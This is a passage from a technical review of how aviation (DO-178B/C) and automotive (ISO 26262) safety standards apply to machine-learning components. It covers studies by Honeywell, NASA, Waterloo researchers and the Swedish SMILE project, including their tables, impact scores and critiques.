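The FAA study had two phases. In the first, NASA's Langley Research Center surveyed the technology, and in the second, Honeywell examined the objectives of DO-178B and DO-178C. Honeywell's analysis was published as Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj (2013), *Final report, regulatory considerations for adaptive systems*, and predates the NASA survey of 2015. The FAA published the combined study without adopting it as policy.

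Honeywell's team considered a verdict on adaptive systems in general infeasible, because the systems vary too much. It chose one example, a flight controller that adjusts its parameters on board by supervised learning. The controller applies the new values only after a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a detected failure, and otherwise keeps a fixed configuration. For each group of objectives the team first wrote down the purpose, mainly from DO-178C's companion document, and then asked why this controller would make the purpose harder to achieve than ordinary software does. The results, in condensed form, were:

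| DO-178C objectives | Harder for the learning controller? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Developing requirements and source code | Yes | Stability must survive every step of refinement, and behaviour depends on past operation |
| Reviewing requirements and code | Yes | Reviewers cannot easily confirm that the documents capture all the evolving behaviour |
| Traceability | Yes | Links do not readily show that every intended function is present and no unintended one is |
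| Compatibility with the aircraft's computer | Yes | The worst-case use of memory and time depends on what the controller has learned |
| Testing the program against its requirements | Yes | Tests cannot cover every learned state |
| Correctness of test procedures | Yes | Testers cannot easily predict the right result |
| Structural coverage | Yes | Covering the code does not amount to covering the learned states |
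| Conformance to coding and design standards; separation of software partitions; explanation of test results | Possibly not | None identified |
| Producing and loading the executable program | No | None |

Most of these difficulties arise because the controller's response depends on both its current inputs and the parameter values it has learned, which can vary continuously. Suppose that a controller has ten learned parameters and that testers try only ten values of each. Each flight condition would then require 10¹⁰ tests, which would take about three years at 100 tests a second. Testers would also need to know the right response for each combination, even though the values learned in service depend on an operating history that nobody prescribed. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that their controller is deterministic once its starting conditions, including the learned values, are known,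 so randomness does not cause these difficulties.

The table shows which objectives adaptation makes harder to meet, but a harder objective may still be possible, so the ratings do not correspond directly to the four verdicts of a gap analysis. For most of the difficult rows, the team proposed formal methods, which prove mathematically that a property holds for a whole range of inputs and states, so those objectives are closest to adaptable. Structural coverage is closest to unsatisfiable. The team wanted to divide the learned states into a manageable number of regions, so that one check could represent each region, and to measure how many regions had been checked, but it knew of no technique for doing either. It also called the table incomplete because, for some objectives, it could not decide whether adaptation caused any special difficulty.

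Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that software assurance alone could not make such a controller safe. They moved much of the work up to the level of the whole system, where engineers would design the controller to have five properties:

1. The learning algorithm is stable and converges, as proofs during development show.
2. Monitors check in flight that it remains so, and start a recovery action if it does not.
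3. The adaptive part takes control only when appropriate.
4. Switching it on or off causes no dangerous jolt, for instance because a fader blends the old and new commands.
5. The controller does not learn from noise. One technique is to suspend learning when the aircraft's motion is too slight to provide useful information.

Once engineers have written these properties as precise requirements, DO-178C can be used as usual to show that the software implements them. The study therefore concluded that regulation did not need a major change, and it recommended giving more credit for analysis and less for testing. That conclusion seems optimistic, because the study acknowledges that some of the necessary modelling and analysis tools did not exist, including adequate ways to show that the final program on the aircraft's computer meets its requirements. The team also had not applied its method to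 a working controller, and recommended that someone do so.

### Fixed networks in the same studies

Honeywell's analysis of DO-178C, including its table, leaves out pre-trained, fixed networks. In the NASA phase of the study, researchers considered these networks and judged their safety concerns similar to those of any other fixed design, with a few additions. Developers should show that the training data correctly represent the intended behaviour and that the network does nothing dangerous anywhere in its operating range, including between the tested points. They should also verify the network with independent data and make sure that nobody can accidentally switch learning back on in service.

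An aircraft fuel gauge shows that this last demand can be practical. Its developers trained a network on a detailed model relating sensor readings to the amount of fuel. Good results on test data could not rule out a false reading between two test points, so the developers proved that the network's output stayed within bounds there. *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* (Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski, 2002) used the same kind of limit on how fast an output can change to bound the errors of fixed networks for all possible inputs. These networks replaced lookup tables in flight control, and the FAA was qualifying a software tool based on the method. Bedford and colleagues' argument for testing networks thus became a usable proof for networks of this class, which have few inputs and a desired function that engineers already know.

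Fixing the weights removes several difficulties in Honeywell's table. Testers no longer face a changing learned state. A feedforward network, in which data pass only from input to output, also performs essentially the same amount of calculation for every input, so its worst-case running time is much easier to determine. Traceability and structural coverage remain difficult because nobody can tell what individual weights are for. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) reports both problems with fixed networks at Level C. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) found every applicable objective achievable at Level D, but only after excluding systems that continue to learn.

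### NASA's 2024 list of evidence

By 2024 NASA had shifted its attention to fixed networks. Agogino, Brat and colleagues wrote *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (2024) for the FAA and for the industry committees preparing new standards. They considered mainly static feedforward networks that developers train offline with supervision. They asked what would justify confidence in such a component, rather than going through DO-178C's objectives one by one.

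Their answer begins with two claims. The component must contribute correctly to the aircraft's functions, judged against a validated statement of what those functions are for, and it must not cause or contribute to a harmful failure. These claims resemble the Overarching Properties, which some researchers have proposed as an alternative to showing each DO-178C objective. Agogino and colleagues then identify evidence for them across the whole development of a model:

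| Category | What the evidence should support | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operating context | The description of operating conditions is valid and complete | Each condition traces to the system requirements |
| Requirements | They are complete, correct, consistent and possible to satisfy | Automated proof that no two requirements conflict |
| Data | They are representative, relevant, complete and accurate | Checks of labels and of the conditions covered |
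| Model | Its design suits the task, and it copes with new and disturbed inputs | Results on independent test data |
| Implementation | The version for the aircraft's computer keeps the trained model's performance | Repeated tests on the executable version |
| Integration | The intended function survives inside the larger system | Tests at several levels of the system |

Each category also includes the results of verifying and validating its work. Ordinary processes still apply to the software that supports the model and to the model's integration into the aircraft.

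Realizability is a stricter condition than consistency. Requirements are consistent if they can all be met for some input, but they are realizable only if a suitable output exists for every input the component may receive. Suppose an altitude display must show at least the sensed altitude but never a value above 10,000 feet. These two requirements are consistent because both can be met at 5,000 feet, but they are not realizable because no output meets both at 12,000 feet. A formal tool can find such a conflict before anyone trains a model.

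The same approach extends to coverage through a metric called FLIP, which requires tests to show how each elementary condition in a formally written requirement contributes to meeting it. Agogino and colleagues propose applying FLIP to training and test data as well as to test cases. For a rule that sounds a warning when an aircraft is too low or too fast, the data would need one example in which height alone triggers the warning and another in which speed alone does. FLIP resembles MC/DC, but it measures how well the data cover the requirements instead of measuring code coverage, which is uninformative for a forward pass. The method works only for requirements that engineers can break into elementary conditions, so it would not work for "detect the runway."

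The data criteria can also conflict. A representative data set contains each situation in its natural proportion, but a model trained on it may learn to ignore rare ones. If one image in 1,000 shows an obstacle, a model that never reports an obstacle is right 99.9 percent of the time. Developers can balance the data by adding images with obstacles, but this makes the set biased by Agogino and colleagues' definition. They accept this bias as desirable for classification, so an assessor cannot require a data set to score well on every criterion.

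Machine-learning components are only partly traceable. Engineers can trace a component's requirements up to those of the aircraft system. Below that level, Agogino and colleagues consider the data to serve as the low-level requirements, because they are examples of the behaviour the model should have. For tasks such as interpreting images, developers cannot readily trace a general requirement to the particular examples that express it. The usual measures of a model's performance, such as its average error, also do not translate readily into the safety objectives for the aircraft.

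An evidence list avoids objectives about things a trained model does not have, but it lacks the fixed set of objectives that DO-178C provides for each level. Agogino and colleagues describe their evidence as a minimum and leave it to a later revision to say how much would be enough for a component of a given criticality. Until someone settles that, a developer can use the list to plan the work but not to determine when a regulator should be satisfied.

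## Scoring every ISO 26262 software method against machine learning

NASA's 2024 list starts from the evidence that developers can gather about a trained model, whereas researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada started from the car safety standard, ISO 26262. They judged whether developers could still use the methods in Part 6 on an ML component, then turned their judgements into percentages and scores. They built on an argument from German industry that the standard's chain of refinement breaks when a car has to interpret its surroundings.

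### The gap in the chain of refinement

Engineers from the testing company TÜV SÜD and the car supplier Bosch made this argument soon after the standard's first edition appeared in November 2011. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, 2012) contrasted anti-lock brakes with systems such as automatic emergency braking. Anti-lock brakes depend on a physical model of the car's own motion that is complete enough for engineers to derive a full specification. An emergency braking system has to interpret and predict the behaviour of other road users, so its designers must rely on assumptions that will sometimes be false. If they relied only on the physical limits of how vehicles move, the system could recognise an unavoidable collision only a few hundred milliseconds ahead.

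Every step down the V-shaped cycle depends on knowledge of the world. Suppose the safety goal is that the emergency brake must never activate unintentionally. Engineers refine this into a rule that the brake must not activate unless the system has detected an obstacle, and then decide how an obstacle appears in radar data. Spanfelner and colleagues call the knowledge behind such a step a deductive model. Verification under ISO 26262 checks that each level agrees with the one above it, but does not check the deductive model itself.

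A deductive model may oversimplify and treat different situations alike. In a case before Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009, an airbag system used acceleration to detect accidents, and a pothole produced the same acceleration as a crash. The airbag opened and led to an accident, although no implementation error in the software could explain it.

In object recognition, the deductive model is usually underspecified. Engineers have only samples of the relation they want, such as thousands of hours of labelled video. They choose a general-purpose function and adjust its parameters until it fits the samples. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the risk with a straight line fitted to a few points from a sine curve. The line may pass close to every sample, but no slope will make it fit the rest of the curve.

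Experts can study the errors of a physical model before anyone builds the system, but an underspecified model takes shape only during development, when much of the software already exists. This leaves a gap between the safety goals, which concern emergency braking, and the lower-level software requirements, which describe a general-purpose learning program. Unit tests can show that every neuron calculates correctly, but not when the car will brake.

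Spanfelner and colleagues proposed treating these shortcomings statistically, as ISO 26262 already treats random hardware failures. For a camera-based system, engineers would list the factors that impair recognition, test combinations of them, and measure how often the system detects an object that is not there. They would then estimate how often such an error violates the safety goal and compare the result with an accepted rate. For a radar that may mistake a drink can for a car, engineers could estimate how often a can lies at a critical distance and angle, or run the finished system on a large set of recorded driving data and count the failures.

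The proposal gives developers a measurable target, but verifying it may take a lot of testing. If the accepted rate were one false activation in a million hours, testers would need about three million hours without one to show with 95 percent confidence that the system met the target. Spanfelner and colleagues initially left the accepted rate to whoever was responsible for the system, but hoped that manufacturers and suppliers would later agree on a common one.

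The Waterloo researchers applied this argument to recognising pedestrians. They cited psychological evidence that rules only partly capture human categories and that people also need examples. On this view, even a better requirements engineer could not specify the task completely. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) repeats this conclusion and adds that perception tests are therefore incomplete in general.

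### Five areas of impact

Salay and colleagues considered all ten parts of the 2011 edition. They counted an area as affected if it concerned software components and an ML component called for different treatment. Five areas met this test, all in Part 3, which covers hazard analysis, or Part 6:

| Area | Problem | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | People may behave dangerously although nothing has malfunctioned | Broaden the definition of a hazard |
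| Faults and failure modes | Training introduces its own faults | Require fault-finding tools designed for ML |
| Training sets | Examples replace a complete specification | Require partial specifications, data requirements and fault tolerance |
| Level of ML use | A single network may replace the whole architecture | Allow ML only in individual components |
| Required techniques | Many techniques assume a conventional programming language | State each technique's purpose instead of its details |

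The first edition of ISO 26262 defined a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. A driver who trusts automated steering too much may stop watching the road even when it works as designed. Long use may also erode the driver's skill, which matters most when the system hands back control. Salay and colleagues thought it too simple to treat all such behaviour as misuse.

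They were less concerned about failures within the component. Training can introduce faults that ordinary programs do not have, for example in the network's structure, the learning algorithm or the data. But all these faults cause the component to produce a wrong output for some input. Most software failures take this form too, so Salay and colleagues concluded that ML creates no new failure modes and that the existing failure analysis still applies.

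This conclusion is reasonable for a single output, but engineers who keep the existing analysis still need new assumptions about how often components fail and whether they fail independently. Developers try to remove every known error from a program, but they expect a trained model to fail occasionally even on inputs that resemble its test data. Two models trained on the same images may also make the same mistakes.

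Salay and colleagues objected most firmly to end-to-end learning, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. A conventional design has separate components for tasks such as finding the lane and planning a path, so assessors can examine each one separately. An end-to-end network has no such components. Even if researchers identified parts with distinct functions inside it, retraining on slightly different data could rearrange them. In some cases the network also needs exponentially more training data than a programmed architecture would.

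They therefore recommended that ISO 26262 allow ML only in individual components. This rule would be hard to enforce, because a developer could call almost the entire driving system one component. The standard restricts the size of components to guard against this, but assessors cannot easily judge the complexity of a network they cannot read.

### Sorting the unit-level techniques

Part 6 contains 75 techniques by the 2017 count, of which 34 apply to single units and 41 to the architecture and the integrated software. Having advised against end-to-end learning, Salay and colleagues assumed that programmers would write the architecture and that ML would appear only inside units. They therefore published results for the 34 unit-level techniques:

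| Class | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ok | A developer can use the technique unchanged | Analysis of boundary values, error guessing, fault injection |
| Adapt | The technique works after some change | Walk-through |
| N/A | The technique concerns code and has no counterpart in a model | No multiple use of variable names |

Most techniques in the "Ok" class treat the unit as a black box. In boundary value analysis, for example, testers choose inputs at the edges of the permitted ranges, regardless of how the unit was built. Fault injection also applies to machine learning, although it alters the unit's internals. Testers can cut connections in a neural network or randomly change its weights and observe the effect.

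About 40 percent of the techniques, or roughly 14 of the 34, fell into the "N/A" class. Ten of these are probably the standard's principles for designing and coding units, such as limited use of pointers and no recursion, since Salay and Czarnecki judged that whole list not applicable a year later. Without that list, only about 4 of the remaining 24 techniques would be inapplicable. The 40 percent figure thus depends heavily on one list, and it would have been much lower if the standard had grouped those principles into two or three items.

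Techniques that the standard highly recommends were more likely to be usable unchanged. But most of these usable techniques belonged to the lower ASILs, so they help least where a failure would be most dangerous.

Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard describe techniques by their intent and maturity. For example, it could require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques instead of forbidding programmers to reuse variable names. This would also help developers who use functional or logic programming languages, which fit the existing rules poorly. For neural networks, many items marked "N/A" would become requirements that nobody can yet meet, because the field has few accepted ways to increase a network's clarity.

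### The impact score

The 2018 report adds the eight coding guidelines to the earlier 75 techniques, for a total of 83. It also asks how much of the standard a developer loses when a component has no specification or when people cannot interpret its implementation. Salay and Czarnecki calculated a score for each ASIL *a*:

S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Both sums run over all methods *m* of one type, either verification or testing. R(m, a) is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at ASIL a, 1 if it recommends it, and 0 if it makes no recommendation. C(m) is 1 if developers can still use the method under the given condition and 0 otherwise. The published score is the average over the four ASILs, so a score of 0.5 means that half of the recommended methods, by weight, are still usable.

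The five methods for testing a unit show how the formula works. Rapita Systems lists the standard's grades for them, which appear below as values of R. The last column contains illustrative judgements for a component without a specification:

| Method | A | B | C | D | C(m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements-based test | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Interface test | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Fault injection test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
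| Resource usage test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Back-to-back test of model and code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Score** | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/8 | 6/10 | |

Requirements-based tests receive a 0 because they need requirements. Back-to-back tests also receive a 0 because they compare the code with a design model, which is itself a form of specification. The four scores are 0.57, 0.57, 0.50 and 0.60, and their average is 0.56.

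The result is sensitive to individual judgements. Testing an interface requires a specification of it, so another analyst might give the interface test a 0 as well, which would lower the average from 0.56 to 0.31. A single judgement matters less in a longer list of methods, but several doubtful judgements could still shift the score considerably.

For the full sets of methods, Salay and Czarnecki obtained these averages:

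| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but an uninterpretable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Almost all testing methods still apply when people cannot read the implementation, because most tests compare outputs with what the specification requires. Verification methods are affected more, since they often involve examining the implementation. Without a specification, about half of the methods in each group no longer apply. The scores hardly vary between ASILs, with standard deviations of at most 0.03.

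The table omits neural networks that interpret camera images, which have neither a specification nor a readable implementation. If a method applies to such a network only when it needs neither, the published scores give a range for each of its scores. Testing loses 0.48 of its weight without a specification and 0.03 without interpretability, so its combined score must lie between 0.49 and 0.52. The verification score could be anywhere from zero to 0.26. By this measure, about half of the standard's testing methods would apply to a pedestrian detector, but at most about a quarter of its verification methods.

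The low score for verification depends on how analysts treat automated tools. According to AbsInt, which sells such tools, the standard recommends control flow and data flow analysis for verifying a software architecture at ASIL A and B and highly recommends them at C and D. It recommends formal verification only at C and D. If only formal verification can be applied to an implementation that people cannot read, the scores for the four levels are 0, 0, 1/5 and 1/5, which average 0.10. If a tool can do all three analyses without a human reader, the score is 1.

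Salay and Czarnecki argued that people need to understand the implementation to interpret even an automated result. But when they assessed the verification clause, they cited a solver that checks properties of neural networks, and found that semantic code analysis does not rely on interpretability. The score of 0.26 therefore looks pessimistic compared with their own discussion of the methods.

The researchers made all the ratings themselves, and the formula does not account for uncertainty in them. It has no value for a method that only partly works, although the 2017 study had classed several techniques as "Adapt". The researchers also chose to count a highly recommended method exactly twice as much as a recommended one. The score measures how much of the standard still applies, on the assumption that its methods are the right things to count, so a component could be unsafe even if 97 percent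 of the testing methods still apply to it.

Both studies also used the 2011 edition. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262*, which maps a software process onto the 2018 edition, shows that the clauses have since changed. Clause 9 now covers "software unit verification" instead of unit testing, and clause 8.4.5, which used to list verification methods, now concerns design criteria, so readers cannot use clause numbers to apply the studies' verdicts to the current edition. ISO/PAS 8800 now extends the standard for AI elements, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

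### Partial specifications for a pedestrian detector

Salay and Czarnecki expected that developers could recover some of the lost methods by writing down what they know about a function. Their partial specification consists of a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the input and output together. If the input satisfies the precondition, the output must satisfy the postcondition. A partial specification must allow at least one output for each legal input, and a complete specification allows exactly one.

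For a detector that answers yes or no, developers can write such constraints as sufficient and necessary conditions. A sufficient condition identifies objects that definitely belong to the class. The report's example is a standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, all properly connected. A necessary condition rules objects out, as when everything 8 feet tall or more is not a pedestrian. Together the two conditions settle some cases and leave others open:

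| Object | Standing figure with all its parts? | Under 8 feet? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing adult | Yes | Yes | Pedestrian |
| Person in a wheelchair | No | Yes | Undecided |
| Litter bin | No | Yes | Undecided |
| Lorry 12 feet tall | No | No | Not a pedestrian |

The conditions do not help distinguish the wheelchair user from the litter bin, so the trained model has to do it, and an error there could kill someone. The conditions are not certain in the other cases either. A mannequin in a shop window satisfies both, and Salay and Czarnecki say only that they hold with high likelihood. Yet in one of the architectures they describe, a program applies the partial specification first and passes only undecided inputs to the trained model. They justify this by saying that the partial specification is "guaranteed to be reliable" where it applies, but the pedestrian conditions are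 not.

Developers can also specify invariants, which are changes to the input that must not change the output. If *g* is a function that adds snow to an image, the detector *F* should satisfy F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image *I*. Testers can then take a labelled image, add snow and reuse the label. The invariant must limit the amount of snow, because enough of it will hide the pedestrian.

Developers can use these constraints to find mislabelled examples, generate new examples, choose a type of model that satisfies an invariant by design, and penalise violations during training. Verification tools can check that the finished model satisfies the constraints, and a monitor can check them again while the car is driving.

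But a program can apply the sufficient condition only if it can recognise a leg or a torso in an array of pixels, and nobody has a complete specification of a leg. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest replacing logical formulas with representations closer to the image, such as a deformable part model, which describes a body as an arrangement of connected parts. People can understand such a model, but developers train it partly from examples, so the specification used to check a learned model would itself be partly learned.

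### Verdicts on the clauses

With partial specifications available, Salay and Czarnecki went through the requirements of Part 6 and discussed those that needed special treatment for ML. They rewrote three of them and assessed the others without changing their wording. The clauses that bear most directly on specification, verification and testing came out as follows:

| Clause (2011 edition) | Subject | Verdict | Rewritten? |
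|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4.1 | Software safety requirements | Partially applicable | Yes |
| 6.4.8 | Verification of those requirements | Applicable | Yes |
| 8.4.4 | Design principles for source code | Not applicable | No |
| 8.4.5 | Verification of unit design and code | Generally applicable, but reliant on interpretability | No |
| 9.4.3 | Unit testing | Generally applicable, with some methods adapted | No |
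| 9.4.5 | Structural coverage | Not directly applicable | Yes |

The original Clause 6.4.1 made safety requirements mandatory for every software function whose failure could violate a higher-level safety requirement. The new version requires the strongest partial specification of each requirement and a specification of the data for training, validation and testing. The data must cover the range of inputs and include more examples of high-risk situations, so that the model makes fewer errors in them. If an object detector outputs both a box around each object and a label, and only the box matters for safety, developers need to apply this rigour only to the box.

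The change to clause 6.4.8 compensates for the incomplete specification. Whoever verifies the requirements must also show that the partial specification and the data requirements together cover the input domain adequately. Salay and Czarnecki suggest dividing the inputs into groups that should produce similar behaviour and sampling from combinations of those groups, as testers of ordinary software do. They set no threshold for "adequate", so the assessor must judge whether the coverage is sufficient.

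The ten coding principles in Clause 8.4.4 account for much of the earlier "N/A" count. Salay and Czarnecki separated these principles from the eight properties they are meant to achieve, such as simplicity, robustness and testability, and found all eight properties relevant to ML. They identified the lack of accepted design principles for achieving these properties in ML as a gap in safety assurance, yet labeled the clause not applicable in their summary. "Unsatisfiable" would be more accurate, because the clause's purpose still applies to ML but developers have no accepted way to meet it.

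The eight methods in clause 8.4.5 produced more varied results. Walk-throughs and inspections require a model that people can interpret. Formal verification requires proof that the trained model satisfies its partial specification, and the proof covers only what that specification contains. Control flow and data flow analysis are meant for code, but analysts may be able to extract similar structures from a decision tree or a neural network.

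Salay and Czarnecki changed little in clause 9.4.5. Their wording still refers to statement coverage, branch coverage and MC/DC, but it requires any tests added to improve coverage to satisfy the data requirements. Branch coverage and MC/DC work directly for decision trees. For neural networks, Salay and Czarnecki pointed to neuron coverage and an adapted form of MC/DC as similar measures that could serve the clause's purpose. Later experiments have given little support to this idea. Borg and colleagues separately named inspections under 8.4.5 and code coverage under 9.4.5 as practices that need special treatment for deep networks.

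The error-detection and error-handling methods in clauses 7.4.14 and 7.4.15 needed the least change, because they surround a component instead of examining it. For example, a car could use a trained pedestrian detector while its confidence is high and otherwise treat every object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. That rule would make the car far too cautious if always applied, but it is a reasonable fallback for a few doubtful objects. Switching to the fallback depends on a trustworthy measure of confidence, and Salay and Czarnecki note that one common measure becomes less reliable for rare inputs.

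### Twelve new requirements

The existing clauses do not mention training, so Salay and Czarnecki added twelve requirements. The first is a decision gate where developers must show that they need ML. They must write an ordinary program instead if it can acceptably meet the safety requirement.

The gate can change the design of a car. Nobody can completely specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and meet that requirement with radar, lidar and conventional signal processing. The second requirement is also safer, because every pedestrian is an obstacle. It is enough for a car that only has to avoid collisions, but not for one that has to choose which of two obstacles to hit when a collision is unavoidable.

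Three requirements concern data. Developers must collect a data set, verify it against the data requirements and quantify its uncertainty, including sensor noise and differences between the training and test data. Two others govern the choice of model type. Developers should use the most interpretable type that can perform the task and justify any less interpretable choice in the safety case. Where possible, they should also choose a type that satisfies the partial specification by design.

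A further requirement is that every feature the model uses be causally related to its output. The average brightness of an image, for example, is not an acceptable sign of a pedestrian, however well the two correlate in the training data. Engineers can easily apply this rule when they choose the features themselves, but a deep network learns its own, so an expert would have to infer them from explanations of individual predictions.

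The remaining requirements cover the training procedure, the division of the data, validation, and the reasons for test results. Developers must analyse why the model passed or failed a test, because a detector that recognises a pedestrian by the pavement behind them has passed for the wrong reason and may fail on a different street. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that this analysis needs some interpretability. The lack of interpretability that made verification difficult therefore also makes testing difficult, although it had seemed to hardly matter there, based on the impact score.

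### Errors on the test set

Clause 9.4.3 requires tests to show, among other things, that a unit achieves its specified functionality. Salay and Czarnecki concluded that every failure on the test set is serious at every ASIL and needs careful assessment. A model that errs on 2 percent of 10,000 test images would give its developers 200 failures to assess, and retraining to correct them might cause new ones.

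The rule is reasonable for ordinary software, since programmers can correct every error they know about. ISO 26262 accepts a very low failure rate for hardware because nobody can eliminate random faults. Nobody can eliminate all of a trained model's errors either, but they are not random in the same sense, because the same image will produce the same mistake every time.

Salay and Czarnecki also wrote that the maximum acceptable error rate should depend on the component's safety requirements and their ASIL. They gave no figures, and it is unclear how an accepted rate above zero fits with a clause under which every known failure is serious. Spanfelner and colleagues faced the same problem in 2012 and chose an accepted rate for the whole system. Salay and Czarnecki later moved closer to that position in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019),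 which treats perception as a form of measurement and uses its uncertainty as a performance measure for defining safety requirements.

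## Automotive interviews, workshops and literature mappings

Salay and Czarnecki rated every method themselves, so their scores cannot show which gaps trouble working engineers most. The Swedish project SMILE asked engineers which gaps troubled them. Its members were the research institute RISE, the truck maker AB Volvo, Volvo Cars, and the engineering firms QRTech and Semcon. Other researchers searched the technical literature for methods that might fill the gaps and arranged them by phase of the V-shaped cycle.

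### Two interviews on the unit-level methods

Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018), in *Automotive safety and machine learning*, used two semi-structured interviews to explore which parts of ISO 26262 fit ML development worst. Henriksson (2020) later summarised the results in *On Improving Validity of Deep Neural Networks in Safety Critical Applications*. The study considered 34 Part 6 methods, the same number that Salay and colleagues had sorted at the unit level. Henriksson described the vast majority as ways to make a unit easier to interpret, and the rest as fault injection and coverage metrics. All of these aims matter for deep networks too, but the standard doesn't include the techniques that would serve them there, such as neuron coverage.

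This description is too broad, because Salay and colleagues' list of usable techniques includes boundary value analysis and error guessing, neither of which helps anyone interpret the code. Henriksson's point holds better for the reviews and coding rules, whose purpose still applies even though the techniques do not.

The interviews pointed to three subjects on which ISO 26262 needs new methods:

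- **Training.** Developers need ways to show that what the model learned matches the function they designed.
- **Sensitivity.** Small changes to an input can cause errors, so testers should disturb known inputs slightly and check that the model still performs well.
- **Test cases.** Training and test data that resemble each other too closely give false confidence. Tests should be more varied, and developers need methods to recognise situations outside the model's scope.

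Two interviews can reveal a gap but are too few to establish how common it is or whether it matters more than another. For comparison, Habibullah, Gay and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies for a later study of requirements and quality in ML-based perception.

### Open questions from the workshops

Borg and colleagues held six workshops with experts from the SMILE companies. Henriksson led the workshop discussions, and Borg and Englund worked on both studies, so agreement between the studies is weak confirmation of their findings.

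The participants discussed a camera that detects animals on the road. If the network misses an animal, the car may hit it, and a false detection may make the car brake hard and be struck from behind. The training images therefore have to match the camera's position and orientation, and even the region where the vehicle will drive. A truck's camera is mounted higher than a car's, and the participants did not know how far a truck maker could reuse images taken from cars.

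They also found four questions that ISO 26262 left open:

1. Is a deep network a software unit or a larger component?
2. Can developers treat its misclassifications as hardware failures, and do the standard's numerical targets for hardware then apply?
3. What does complete test coverage mean for a network, and how much is sufficient?
4. Which measures of accuracy belong in the requirements, and should they also serve as targets for verification?

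The answer to the hardware question matters a lot because the standard's target for ASIL D is less than one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so if every misclassified image counted as a dangerous failure, the network could misclassify only about one image in ten trillion. The target becomes realistic only if engineers can show that a single misclassified image rarely endangers anyone, for instance because the car tracks each animal across many images.

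Participants preferred to work around the network, using a form of the safety cage that monitors the network's inputs for images unlike the training data. When it detects one, it hands control to a "safe track" that contains no ML. Developers could build the safe track with the existing methods of ISO 26262. This is the clearest indication in either study of where practitioners thought those methods could still be used.

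### What 49 practitioners ranked highest

In July and August 2017, Borg and colleagues also surveyed 49 practitioners, of whom 20 worked mainly in the car industry and 14 in aerospace. They recruited respondents through the project's contacts and LinkedIn groups, so the sample does not represent either industry.

| Response | Practitioners out of 49 |
|---|---|
| ML in safety-critical applications will be important to my organisation | 29 |
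| My organisation finds ML features particularly hard to verify and validate | 29 |
| My organisation is well prepared for this work | 10 |
| Robustness is an extremely important challenge | 29 |
| Simulated test cases are an extremely promising solution | 18 |

Robustness ranked highest among seven challenges, with a median rating of "extremely" important. The other six each had a median rating of "moderately" important, so the ranking does little to distinguish them. Robustness technically means functioning correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions, but workshop participants usually took it to mean "something you can trust", so its top ranking does not identify a particular gap in a standard.

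The ranking may also depend on who answered. None of the respondents considered themselves an ML expert, and eight had no knowledge of ML. Those who knew more about it tended to give higher ratings to transparency, meaning the difficulty of seeing inside a model (a correlation of 0.61), and to the vast number of possible inputs (0.54). A survey of specialists might therefore have ranked both challenges higher.

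Respondents did not rate the methods of ISO 26262 one by one. Borg and colleagues ruled out source code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing, but they cited Salay and colleagues for this. The survey therefore provides no independent check of the Waterloo verdicts on individual methods. It does show that industry and academia have different priorities. Most solutions in the literature involved formal proofs, control theory or probabilistic methods, while practitioners rated simulated test cases as most promising and probabilistic methods as least promising.

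### Techniques arranged along the V

Borg and colleagues collected 64 papers by following citations from an initial 14. The 29 papers from 2002 to 2007 mostly concerned adaptive flight controllers, and the 25 from 2013 to 2016 mostly concerned cars, so the researchers urged car makers to learn from aerospace. They also matched each proposed solution to the challenge it addressed, and found no solution for specifying requirements or for integrating ML with conventional components. This result is more useful than the survey ranking because most of the difficulties with Part 6 follow from the missing specification.

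Serna, Diemert and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap between ISO 26262 and Machine Learning*, observed that researchers were publishing individual techniques with little guidance on how these could support a safety standard. They surveyed recent work for techniques that could help meet ISO 26262's requirements, mapped them onto the V-model, and discussed how applicable they were in each major phase. A developer can use such a map to find candidate methods for activities such as unit verification.

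Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *A Survey on Methods for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Based Systems*, also sorted methods by phase, for use in a safety argument. They recorded how mature each method was and which types of model it suited. Recording maturity is useful because a technique that has worked only on a small research network should count for less than one with a record in industry. They identified remaining needs, including more powerful solvers for formal proofs, ways to build expert knowledge into models, and evidence that data are representative.

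A literature mapping is better evidence that methods are missing than that existing ones are adequate. If a careful search finds no method for a phase, developers probably have a real gap there. Finding five methods, however, does not show that any of them is good enough for ASIL D. Part 6 of ISO 26262 grades its methods by ASIL, whereas a literature survey can show only that a technique exists and how well it performed in experiments.

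The input monitor in the safety cage illustrates the difference. It would serve as an error-detection method, and several research groups have published suitable detectors. Henriksson tested three of them on four types of image-classification network. Each detector gives every input an anomaly score and rejects inputs that score too high. Henriksson repeated the tests every ten rounds of training, using three sets of unfamiliar inputs, one of them random noise.

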